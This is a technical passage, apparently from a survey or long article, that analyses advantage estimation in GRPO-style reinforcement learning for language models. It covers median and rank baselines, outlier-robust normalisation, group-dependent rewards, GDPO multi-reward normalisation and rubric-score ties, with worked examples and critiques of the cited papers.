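The gain for the base model came entirely from questions that require combining several facts. On the four tests of such questions, average accuracy rose from 20.8 to 35.3 with the blend, while on the three tests of simpler questions it stayed at 50.1. With GRPO, the base model settled at about one search per question, compared with about 2.5 with the blend. For the instruction-tuned model, GRPO's training collapsed, which inflates the 11.3-point gap.

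Zhu and colleagues argue that removing the comparison between strategies helps because GRPO reinforces a strategy according to its current results. A model that has not yet learned to use several searches does badly when it tries, so GRPO makes multiple searches rarer before the model can get better at them. Comparing these attempts only with one another lets the model improve the strategy first. The blend's higher score, especially for the base model, suggests that a weaker comparison between strategies is still useful.

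Stratification requires the program to identify each answer's type. This is easy when the type is the number of searches, but much harder when it is the method used to solve a maths problem.

### Replacing the mean with the median

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, keeps a single baseline for the group but makes it the median, which one very high reward can't move far. The target is training with only two or four answers per prompt, where the mean is noisiest. To train on G answers, the program samples G + 1, so that the group has an odd size, and computes

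Aᵢ = (rᵢ − median) / (MAD + ε)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the rewards from their median, and ε is a small constant. The program then leaves out the answer with the median reward, whose advantage is zero, and trains on the other G answers.

In the group of eight, the median is 0. The distances from it are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the MAD is also 0. The MAD is 0 whenever more than half of the rewards are equal. This is true of every odd-sized group of pass-or-fail rewards, because one of the two values always has a majority.

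Kim's only safeguard against a MAD of zero is ε, and the paper doesn't give its value. If ε were 0.0001, the advantages in the group of eight would be 0 for the zeros, +10,000 for the ones and +30,000 for the best answer. AdamW, which Kim used, would cancel much of a uniform increase in the advantages, but groups with a MAD of zero would still outweigh the others, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model would become negligible. Ties also undermine the plan to train on G answers, because every answer at the median gets an advantage of zero. In a group of nine with two passes, only those two contribute to the reward part of the update.

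The results are still good when groups are small. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on grade-school maths. The middle column shows a control that samples one extra answer, subtracts the ordinary mean and drops the answer with the smallest advantage.

| Answers used per prompt | GRPO | GRPO with an extra answer | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92 | 79.68 | 83.54 |
| 4 | 81.34 | 80.36 | 84.01 |
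| 8 | 84.53 | 83.25 | 84.60 |

Across five combinations of model and dataset, the median raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points with two answers per prompt, and by 0.02 to 2.6 points with eight. The control suggests that the extra answer alone doesn't explain the gains. The comparison is less certain for groups of two, because the paper's main results list four sampled answers for the run that scored 83.54, while the control comparison lists three. Kim also reports gains for a reward that combines accuracy with format, but the numbers are labelled as placeholders in the table's caption, so they aren't evidence.

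Kim attributes the gains to fewer sign reversals. In a separate experiment, randomly flipping the signs of advantages during training reduced accuracy, by about 4 per cent when 5 per cent were flipped. But random flips can affect the best answer in a group, while natural reversals mostly affect answers close to the mean, whose advantages are small. Kim also found that the median baseline gave the wrong sign clearly less often than the mean, even with two answers. The usual median of two numbers equals their mean, so that difference must come from some other detail of the measurement.

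The missing divisor could also explain part of the gains. Dr. GRPO, which does not normalise its advantages, provides a partial check. Its accuracy on the same task with two answers per prompt rose from 79.15 to 85.36 with a median baseline. If Kim left out the MAD there too, as the description suggests, the median helps without it.

When rewards form clusters, the median can be less stable than the mean. It is robust to a few extreme values, but it jumps from one cluster to another when the majority changes. Suppose a group contains nine research reports, one graded 60 and the rest graded either 20 or 80. If the number graded 20 drops from five to three, the median jumps from 20 to 80, and with a median baseline the advantage of the report graded 60 falls from +40 to −20. The mean rises only from 44.4 to 57.8, so with a mean baseline the report's advantage falls from +15.6 to +2.2 and stays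 positive.

### One extreme reward

An outlier affects the divisor as well as the baseline. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as one reward in a group of G answers grows without limit, its GRPO advantage approaches √(G − 1) and all the others approach −1/√(G − 1), so the differences between the others disappear. In the group of eight, answers that score 1 have GRPO advantages 1.01 higher than answers that score 0. That difference shrinks to 0.31 if the best reward is 10 instead of 3, and to 0.03 if it is 100.

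A robust baseline alone doesn't solve this. If the divisor ignores the outlier, the outlier's own advantage grows without limit. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the other answers become indistinguishable again. Li, Tian and colleagues therefore also compress each reward's distance u from the baseline:

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Small distances barely change, and no distance can exceed κ. The program then divides by the root mean square of the compressed distances, with a minimum to keep the divisor above zero. With a baseline of 0 and κ = 2, answers that score 1 and 0 end up 1.21 apart when the best reward is 3, 1.08 apart when it is 10 and 1.07 apart when it is 100.

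However, the best answer's advantage is also nearly the same in all three cases, between 2.25 and 2.39. This compression is sensible if a reward of 100 comes from a scoring error, but it loses much of the most valuable information in the group if the reward comes from an excellent answer.

Li, Tian and colleagues use a more elaborate baseline estimator than a median. It splits the rewards into blocks, estimates a robust centre for each and adjusts the median of those centres by counting how many lie below a series of thresholds. Discrete rewards often land exactly on a threshold, so the estimator counts each tie as one half. Without this rule, it could shift the baseline even when all the rewards are equal. To withstand one corrupted block and one corrupted reward in each of the others, the method needs at least nine rewards, one more than the common group size of eight. They report consistent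 improvements over GSPO, a relative of GRPO, but their full method also changes how token probabilities enter the update.

### Using only the order of the scores

Ranks go further and ignore distances altogether. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that this suits reward models trained on human preferences. Such a model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, so it should be better at ordering answers than at measuring how much they differ. GOPO gives the best answer in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them:

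Aᵢ = 2 − 4(ρᵢ − 1)/(G − 1)

where ρᵢ is the answer's rank, with 1 for the best.

The argument is plausible but overstated. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0.1 means a probability of about 52 per cent, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent. These probabilities may be poorly calibrated, but they give some indication of which orderings to trust. GOPO discards the size of the gaps, so like GRPO it gives near ties as much weight as clear differences in quality.

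Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarisation, chat and instruction following, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and groups of eight. GPT-5 judged the summaries and chat answers. For the largest model, GOPO's summaries won between 52 and 61 per cent of comparisons with GRPO's at the same training step, and its chat answers won between 46 and 59 per cent. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps.

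Part of that speed may come from larger updates. The mean squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) under GOPO, where G is the group size. For groups of eight, the GOPO value is 1.71. Choi and colleagues note that GOPO also moves away from the starting model faster than GRPO does. Comparing GOPO with a GRPO run whose advantages are multiplied by 1.31, the square root of 1.71, would show how much of the benefit comes from ranking.

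The paper gives no rule for ties. Ties are rare with the fine-grained scores from the reward models it used, but common with whole-number marks. If a program sorted the group of eight and broke ties by position in the list, the five answers that scored 0 would get advantages of +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. One of the worst answers would therefore be reinforced, while others with the same score would be penalised.

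The standard solution is to give tied answers the average of their ranks. Subtracting the mean rank then leaves a simple quantity:

centred rank = (answers below − answers above) / 2

In the group of eight, this gives advantages of −1.5 for a reward of 0, +2 for a reward of 1 and +3.5 for a reward of 3. The best answer has less than twice the advantage of each middling one, compared with more than six times when the program subtracts the mean. Its share of the total positive advantage falls from 76 to 47 per cent. With pass-or-fail rewards, average ranks make no important difference, because they equal the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by G/2.

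Ranks can also favour the wrong strategy. Suppose copying a slow program earns a reward of 1, while trying to speed it up earns 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Trying to speed it up earns 2 on average, twice as much as copying, but loses nine out of ten comparisons with a copy, so training on ranks would teach the model to copy.

The table shows the advantage of an answer that scores 1 in three groups, before any division.

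| Method | Five 0s, two 1s, one 3 | Five 0s, two 1s, one 10 | One 0, two 1s, five 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | +0.375 | −0.5 | −1.125 |
| Group mean, but at least 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.125 |
| Median | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Average rank | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Using the median or ranks limits the effect of a single extreme reward on the middling answer's advantage. None of the methods gives that answer an advantage of the same sign in all three groups, and a method that raises the average reward shouldn't. An answer that scores 1 should be encouraged if the policy mostly scores 0, but discouraged if it mostly scores 3.

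### When the reward itself depends on the group

So far, each answer's reward has been independent of the other answers in its group, and only its advantage has depended on them. Some rewards also depend on the group. One example is a win rate, the share of the other answers that an answer beats. Another is a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, as in the diversity rewards that Li, Zhang and colleagues used for chat.

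Such rewards break the argument for subtracting a group mean, which relies on the other rewards not depending on the answer under judgement. If my answer affects your reward and your reward is part of my baseline, then my answer affects my own baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out the consequence. The average update credits each answer with

its own reward + α · (its effect on the total reward of the others)

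α is 1 for the gradient of the group's average reward, 0 with a fixed baseline, and −1/(G − 1) when the group mean is subtracted. In the last case, lowering the other answers' rewards raises an answer's advantage. This result leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

Win rates are fairly harmless. With ties counting as half a win, the win rates in a group always average one half, so no update can raise the average reward, and the true gradient of that average is zero. Training still improves the answers, because each answer earns more reward by beating the others. But if a program adds a win rate to an ordinary reward, subtracting the group mean multiplies the weight of the win rate by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers in the group. This doubles the weight in groups of two and raises it by 14 per cent in groups of eight.

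Subtracting the group mean works worse for diversity bonuses. In a group of two answers that both have a quality of 0.8, both earn the same bonus if they differ and neither earns one if they are identical. Their rewards are equal in either case, so both advantages are zero and training never favours different answers. For a bonus based on comparing pairs, subtracting the mean keeps only (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of the intended weight, where G is the group size. This fraction is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it stays below 1/2 for groups of any size.

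For a simple bonus of this kind, a developer can compensate by multiplying its coefficient by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight, but no coefficient works in groups of two. If the reward multiplies quality by diversity, no coefficient restores the true gradient at any group size.

The remedy, Team-GRPO, credits an answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. Let R(group) be the total reward of the whole group and R(group without i) the total after removing answer i and recalculating the other rewards. The advantage is

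Aᵢ = R(group) − (G/(G − 1)) · R(group without i)

The second term doesn't depend on answer i, so it is a valid baseline. For bonuses based on pairs, the program already has the numbers needed to compute it. Groups of two need a separate estimate of this term, because removing answer i leaves no pair to compare.

One experiment trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce how people in different countries answer survey questions. The reward favoured answers that were common in the real survey and penalised answers that matched others in the group. On new questions, the untrained model's distribution had a squared error of 0.197. With groups of two, GRPO raised it to 0.491, because the model nearly always gave the majority's answer. A baseline that ignored the group reduced the error to 0.131, and Team-GRPO reduced it to 0.081. With groups of eight, GRPO's error was 0.179, still more than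 twice Team-GRPO's 0.077.

In another experiment, on open-ended prompts, the reward was quality multiplied by diversity. The untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts. After training with groups of two, GRPO gave 2.65 and Team-GRPO gave 4.56. But GRPO's first answer scored higher on quality, at 9.04 compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO. A developer who needs only one good answer might prefer GRPO's result, but could get it more directly by leaving diversity out of the reward.

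## Adding several rewards into one score

Developers rarely want only correct answers. They may also want each answer in a set format and under a length limit. They usually score each requirement separately, add the scores and use the total as the reward. With equal weights, n pass-or-fail rewards have 2ⁿ possible combinations but only n + 1 possible totals. For example, rewards for correctness, format and length have eight combinations and four totals.

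Adding the rewards hides which ones an answer earned, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format.

Dividing by the standard deviation then hides how far apart the totals are. In a group of two rollouts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. With two rewards, totals of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1, and so do totals of 0 and 2. The better rollout gets the same advantage whether it earned one more reward than the other or two more.

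### Normalising before adding

*GDPO* calls this loss of detail "reward collapse". The method it proposes, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward before adding. For each prompt, the program samples G answers and scores each on all n rewards. It then takes three steps:

1. For each reward k, subtract the group's mean for that reward and divide by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢₖ = (rᵢₖ − μₖ)/σₖ. A reward that every answer earns, or none does, contributes zero.
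2. Multiply by the developer's weights and add: Sᵢ = w₁Aᵢ₁ + … + wₙAᵢₙ.
3. Subtract the mean of S over the whole batch and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

In the example, rollouts with totals of 0 and 1 differ on one reward, so they get −1 and +1, while those with totals of 0 and 2 differ on both and get −2 and +2. (The paper's values are ±0.71 and ±1.41 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) If these two groups were the whole batch, the third step would divide all four values by 1.58, giving ±0.63 and ±1.26.

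Each group's values of S already average zero, so the third step only divides every value in the batch by the same number. This stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. *GDPO* reports that training occasionally failed to converge without this step. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adjusts the divisor for correlations between rewards, finds that its adjustment can reduce to another shared factor when combined with GDPO.

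### Counting distinct advantages

*GDPO* supports the method by counting how many different sets of advantages each formula can produce. The gap between GDPO and GRPO widens with more rollouts, and also with more rewards when the number of rollouts is fixed at four. The counts below are for two pass-or-fail rewards and ignore the order of the rollouts.

| Rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without division by σ | GDPO |
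|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 8 | 29 | 36 | 81 |

With two rollouts, not dividing the total by σ works as well as GDPO. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1, the same two-to-one ratio as GDPO. The example therefore supports dropping the division, but only the larger groups distinguish GDPO from that simpler change.

One example in *GDPO* is wrong. It has three rollouts that each total 1, because the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). *GDPO* states that normalising the two rewards separately gives these rollouts nonzero advantages. But the normalised rewards are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which add to zero for each rollout. The same happens in a group of any size when two pass-or-fail rewards always disagree.

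Having more distinct advantages is also not better in itself, since adding random noise to every reward would make nearly every advantage distinct. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that normalising the total discards all information about how answers with the same weighted sum trade off one reward against another. That is a loss only if the weighted sum fails to express what the developer wants, because otherwise two answers with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages.

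### Results on tools, maths and code

*GDPO* compares the method with GRPO on three tasks. In tool calling, models learned to call software functions and received a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. In maths, they were rewarded for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. In code, they were rewarded for the share of tests passed, with a length reward available only to programs that passed every test and, in some runs, a reward for running without errors. The main score below is average accuracy for tool calling and maths, and the average share of tests passed for code. The last two columns give the share of answers that broke the format rule in tool calling, or the length limit in maths and code. All figures are percentages.

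| Task | Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Rule broken, GRPO | Rule broken, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 19.3 |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Maths | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Maths | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Maths | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
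| Code, two rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 37.5 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 12.3 | 12.1 |
| Code, three rewards | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 37.5 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 15.5 | 12.1 |

GDPO has the better average in every row, but the gains in the main score are uneven. With the smallest model, it was more accurate than GRPO on all five maths benchmarks. With the two larger models, it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in four and level in one. The improvement in keeping to the length limit was more consistent. The tool-calling figures are the most reliable because they are averages over five runs.

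The tool-calling experiment also included GRPO without the division by σ. It reached 29.3 per cent accuracy with the smaller model, but none of its test answers had the right format. *GDPO* takes this as a sign that dropping the division can make training unstable. A simpler explanation is that correctness could vary by six points within a group and format by only one, so correctness dominated the total. GRPO has the same imbalance, but when a group's answers are equally correct, dividing by σ scales up the differences in format.

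Separate normalisation helps most when rewards have different spreads. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed *MO-GRPO* for this case some months before GDPO, using the same method without the third step. They prove that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward k and the GRPO advantage is σₖ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both are 0.71.

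This imbalance caused a severe failure when Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One output was a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36 per cent of the time. When each reward was normalised separately, it preferred them 69 per cent of the time, and both scores rose slightly.

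### Small differences at full size

Normalising each reward separately gives it a standard deviation of 1 within the group, unless every answer receives the same value. A reward that nearly every answer earns therefore has the same spread as one that half the answers earn. Suppose a group has eight answers. Four are correct, and all have the right format except one of the correct ones. The table gives the advantages without GDPO's shared rescaling.

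| Answer | Number | GRPO, equal rewards | GRPO, format worth 0.1 | GDPO | GDPO, format weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 3 | +1.29 | +1.05 | +1.38 | +1.04 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | −0.77 | +0.84 | −1.65 | +0.74 |
| Wrong, right format | 4 | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.62 | −0.96 |

GRPO applied to the plain total of the rewards treats the badly formatted correct answer like a wrong one. GDPO pushes it down more than twice as hard as a wrong one, because format failures are rare in this group and the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude. With pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, each normalised reward follows the arcsine objective for its own pass rate. If the pass rate is 99 per cent for format and 50 per cent for correctness, an improvement in format then counts five times as much as an equal improvement in correctness. In groups of eight, it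 counts about 1.4 times as much.

The table also shows that GDPO cancels the scales a developer chooses for the rewards. A developer who thinks format matters a tenth as much as correctness might make the format reward 0.1 instead of 1. The badly formatted correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.84 under GRPO, but under GDPO, dividing by σ cancels the 0.1 and the advantage stays at −1.65. With GDPO, the developer has to apply the 0.1 as a weight after normalisation, as in the last column. A team that switches from GRPO to GDPO without moving its scales into the weights will unintentionally change how much each reward counts.

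*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automatically reduces the influence of rewards that are already nearly perfect. It multiplies each normalised reward by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's average over the batch as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the effect. If the eight answers above were the whole batch and γ were 1, correctness would get a weight of 0.5 and format 0.125. The badly formatted correct answer would then get +0.17 and the wrong answers −0.45.

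This method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths with two or three rewards, with one training run per configuration. However, a low average does not always mean that a reward can improve. If a checker rejects most good answers, its reward stays low and keeps a high weight however long training lasts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has already mastered.

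Other criticisms concern GDPO's equal treatment of goals that differ in importance. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as one of five normalised rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of reward weighting, so conflicting goals can still interfere with each other. *What Broke & Why* logs four attempts to use GDPO or its variants, none of which beat a baseline that made secondary rewards conditional on correctness. It attributes the failure of the first attempt, which used five rewards, to a diluted correctness signal. These results are weak evidence against GDPO itself, because one later attempt ran out of memory and another was unstable.

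### When format supplies the signal

An easy reward can also produce nearly all of the advantages. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model on questions about coordinate plots. A typical question required the model to find the lowest point and give its x-coordinate. The reward was one half for a correct answer plus one half for putting the answer in the required tags. Each group had five answers. In a control condition, they replaced every training image with a blank grey one, so the model could only guess.

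At the first step of the control runs, only 2 to 5 per cent of the groups for these questions contained both right and wrong answers. Yet 61 to 64 per cent had nonzero advantages, because some answers had the tags and others didn't. Suppose all five answers are wrong and four have the tags. The four tagged answers get a reward of 0.5 and the other gets 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of +0.5 and −2 respectively. The advantages would be the same if format were worth 0.01, since dividing by σ cancels the scale whenever only format varies.

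The model learned to produce correct tags, which these advantages rewarded. In three of the control runs, the share of answers with correct tags rose from about 87 per cent to nearly 100 in 30 steps, while the share of correct answers was still between 2 and 5 per cent at the end. When Ye and colleagues tested control models with real images, accuracy at finding and reading points was on average 3 percentage points lower than before training, whereas models trained with real images gained 32 percentage points.

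GDPO wouldn't solve this problem. If every answer is wrong, correctness contributes zero, and format still contributes its full positive or negative amount. Discarding groups with equal total rewards wouldn't help either, because the totals differ. A developer can detect the problem by counting mixed groups separately for each reward. The format signal also faded quickly here. Averaged over the first five steps, the share of groups with nonzero advantages was already down to 26 to 32 per cent, and it kept falling as the tags became universal.

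Developers can't always tell in advance which reward will be easy. In the tool-calling task, *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off quickly under GRPO while the format reward was still changing.

### Making one reward depend on another

Lowering the weight of an easy reward may not be enough to protect a harder one. In *GDPO*'s maths experiments, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

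A more direct solution is to give the length reward only to correct answers. The possible totals are still 0, 1 and 2, but a wrong answer now always scores 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. Each total therefore corresponds to one combination of rewards, and neither GRPO nor GDPO can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

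| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short answer, weight 1 | 68.3 (0.9) | 68.8 (0.2) |
| For short correct answers, weight 1 | 68.3 (10.7) | 70.4 (4.9) |
| For short correct answers, weight 0.25 | 70.6 (20.2) | 71.2 (13.8) |

With the conditional reward and the lower weight, GDPO's lead in accuracy shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6, although its answers still exceed the limit less often. The reward's design and weight therefore matter at least as much for accuracy as the choice between GRPO and GDPO.

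Developers can also assign a reward to each combination of outcomes instead of adding separate scores. *AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that answers questions about long documents and takes notes as it reads. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether a second model can answer from the notes alone. It is 2 if both succeed, 0 if only the answer is correct, −0.1 if only the notes are good enough and −1 if both fail. GRPO then normalises these values within each group, so a correct answer with poor notes can gain or lose probability depending on the rest of its group.

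On two benchmarks, this reward raised accuracy by 2.3 and 2.7 points over a reward for the answer alone. Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with a plain sum or with GDPO, so the gain may come from checking the notes rather than from how the rewards are combined. The approach also becomes laborious with more rewards, since five pass-or-fail outcomes would require a value for each of 32 combinations.

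## Ties and clusters in rubric and judge scores

Many open-ended tasks, such as answering a patient's question, can't be checked automatically, so developers use a judge model to score each answer. Some have the judge give a whole-number grade. Others have it mark each criterion in a rubric as met or unmet, and use the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. A rubric reward is a sum of pass-or-fail rewards, so it doesn't show which criteria an answer met, just as a combined score for correctness and format doesn't show which of the two an answer got right.

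### Where the lumps come from

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 7 points for advising the reader to call an ambulance and 1 point each for three details: likely causes, what to do while waiting, and which medicines to avoid. The reward is the points earned divided by 10. A response can meet or miss the four criteria in 16 combinations, but these produce only eight different scores.

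| Details covered | Score without the ambulance advice | Score with it | Patterns behind each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 |

The heavily weighted criterion splits the scores into two clusters, with no scores between 0.3 and 0.7. The equal weights on the details produce ties, so an answer that covers causes and medicines gets the same score as one that covers causes and waiting.

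The answers in a group usually receive fewer distinct scores than the rubric allows. A criterion that every answer meets, or that every answer misses, adds the same amount to every reward, so subtracting the group mean removes it. If all eight answers recommend an ambulance and mention the causes, the only possible scores are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured how often a criterion gets the same verdict for every answer in a group. They sampled answers from three small language models on four sets of prompts and had GPT-5.5 judge every criterion. Between 52 and 81 per cent of criteria were unanimous, depending on the model and the prompts. If seven of ten equally weighted criteria are unanimous, eight answers can have at most four different scores, so at least 4 of the 28 pairs of answers must tie.

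When a judge gives whole-number grades, lumps form because it favours certain numbers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o to grade answers from 1 to 99 and recorded the probability it assigned to each grade. On one benchmark, each multiple of five had an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for a number one above or below it. The 19 multiples of five therefore received about two thirds of the total probability.

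### How often answers tie

In Yazdani and colleagues' groups of eight, 5.8 per cent of pairs tied on medical prompts and 20.6 per cent on science prompts. These rates hardly changed for group sizes between 2 and 32. RaR Science, another set of science prompts, had a tie rate of 60.2 per cent in a separate sample.

Whole groups tie much less often. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model mainly on medical questions, with an average of 11.5 equally weighted criteria per question. All eight rewards were equal in 2.8 per cent of groups during the first pass through the data and in 7.7 per cent during the third. Of these tied groups, 65 per cent had full marks in the first pass and 85 per cent in the third.

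Rubric rewards also vary much less between answers to the same prompt than between prompts. With groups of eight answers per prompt, differences within groups accounted for 15.7 per cent of the total reward variance on Yazdani and colleagues' medical prompts and 17.6 per cent on their science prompts. The rest came from differences in average reward between prompts, and subtracting the group mean removes these.

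Two equally good answers should get equal rewards, and giving them different ones only adds noise. Breaking a tie helps when it reveals a real difference that the reward missed. This can happen when different patterns of verdicts add up to the same total, or when no criterion covers the difference.

### Scoring a rubric like an exam

Item response theory, a method for analysing exam questions, can separate answers with equal totals but different verdicts. It treats each verdict as evidence about a single underlying quality, z. Criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, and an answer of quality z meets it with probability

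P(criterion j met) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal distribution. The probability is one half when z equals bⱼ. The larger aⱼ is, the more steeply the probability rises with quality, and the stronger the evidence from the verdict.

Yazdani and colleagues use as the reward the value of z that maximises the probability of the observed verdicts multiplied by a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Without the prior, an answer that met every criterion would have an infinite reward.

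Take two criteria with a discrimination of 1, one with difficulty 0 and the other with difficulty 1. If the prior has a variance of 1, the scores are:

| Criteria met | Share of points | Item-response score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.04 |
| Only the harder one | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Only the easier one | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.59 |

Meeting only the harder criterion now scores slightly more than meeting only the easier one. (With a logistic curve in place of Φ, the two would still tie, because the ranking would depend only on the sum of aⱼ over the criteria met.) The gap is tiny, but GRPO can inflate it by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers in a group of eight meet only the harder criterion and the other four meet only the easier one. All eight have the same point total, so scoring by points produces no update. With item-response scores, the first four get an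 advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the whole update depends on the estimated difficulties being right.

The method also discards the rubric's weights. In the chest-pain example, the 7 points for recommending an ambulance would have no effect on the reward. Omitting that advice would still lower the reward a lot if nearly every answer included it, because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality. But a criterion can be vital without being easy or closely related to the others. If a developer had weighted such a criterion for safety reasons, discarding the weight would remove that protection.

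A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it can be updated with new verdicts during training. Predicted difficulty correlated with the share of answers that fail the criterion at 0.38 to 0.48, so the predictions are informative but rough.

The table shows how the new scores changed groups of eight, with both rewards calculated from the same verdicts.

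| Prompts | Measure | Point totals | Item-response scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tied pairs | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Medical | Share of variance within prompts | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Science | Tied pairs | 20.6% | 19.1% |
| Science | Share of variance within prompts | 17.6% | 24.1% |

Answers with different patterns of verdicts almost never get exactly the same item-response score, so nearly all the remaining ties should be between answers with identical verdicts. By that reasoning, about 62 per cent of the original ties on medical prompts and 93 per cent on science prompts were between answers with identical verdicts. No formula that uses only the verdicts can separate these answers. Either they are equally good, or they differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

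### Whether item-response rewards improve training

Yazdani and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on each reward and measured the share of rubric criteria that their answers met, averaged over the four sets of prompts. Item-response scores raised this share from 73.4 to 75.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B. The change was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had one training run, so only the Qwen3.5-4B result suggests a benefit, and a repeat might not reproduce it. Item-response scores also led to shorter answers for every model and set of prompts, which could be an advantage.

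Breaking ties does not seem to explain the gain for Qwen3.5-4B. Two other runs used item-response scores with every discrimination set to 1 and difficulties calculated from observed pass rates. These scores should also separate many ties, but the runs reached only 73.4 and 73.6 per cent. POW3R achieved about half of the gain without item response theory, reaching 74.3 per cent. It keeps a weighted sum but gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary within the group.

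The theory's main assumption is that all the criteria in a rubric measure the same quality. Yazdani and colleagues tested how consistently the criteria rank answers by splitting each rubric at random and comparing the two halves' rankings. With point totals, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.12 and 0.27. A value of 0.25 means that, without ties, the halves put five pairs of answers in eight in the same order, compared with four by chance. Item-response scores raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.28 on RaR Science, but by less than 0.04 on the other prompts. The weak agreement could mean that the rubrics measure several qualities, or that answers to the same prompt are too similar to rank reliably. If a rubric contains real trade-offs, such as brevity against completeness, a single quality score is the wrong model.

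### Reading the judge's whole distribution

A judge calculates a probability for every possible grade before giving one. Programs usually keep only the most likely grade, which discards information. Suppose a judge puts 60 per cent of its probability on a grade of 7 for each of two answers, and the remaining 40 per cent on 8 for the first answer and on 6 for the second. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the expected grades, which are averages weighted by probability, are 7.4 and 6.6.

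Wang, Zhang and Choi compared these methods on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The judge graded each answer separately, without explaining its reasoning first. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

| Judge | Score used | Ties, 9-point scale | Ties, 99-point scale | Accuracy, 9-point scale | Accuracy, 99-point scale |
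|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely | 17% | 20% | 84.0 | 81.7 |
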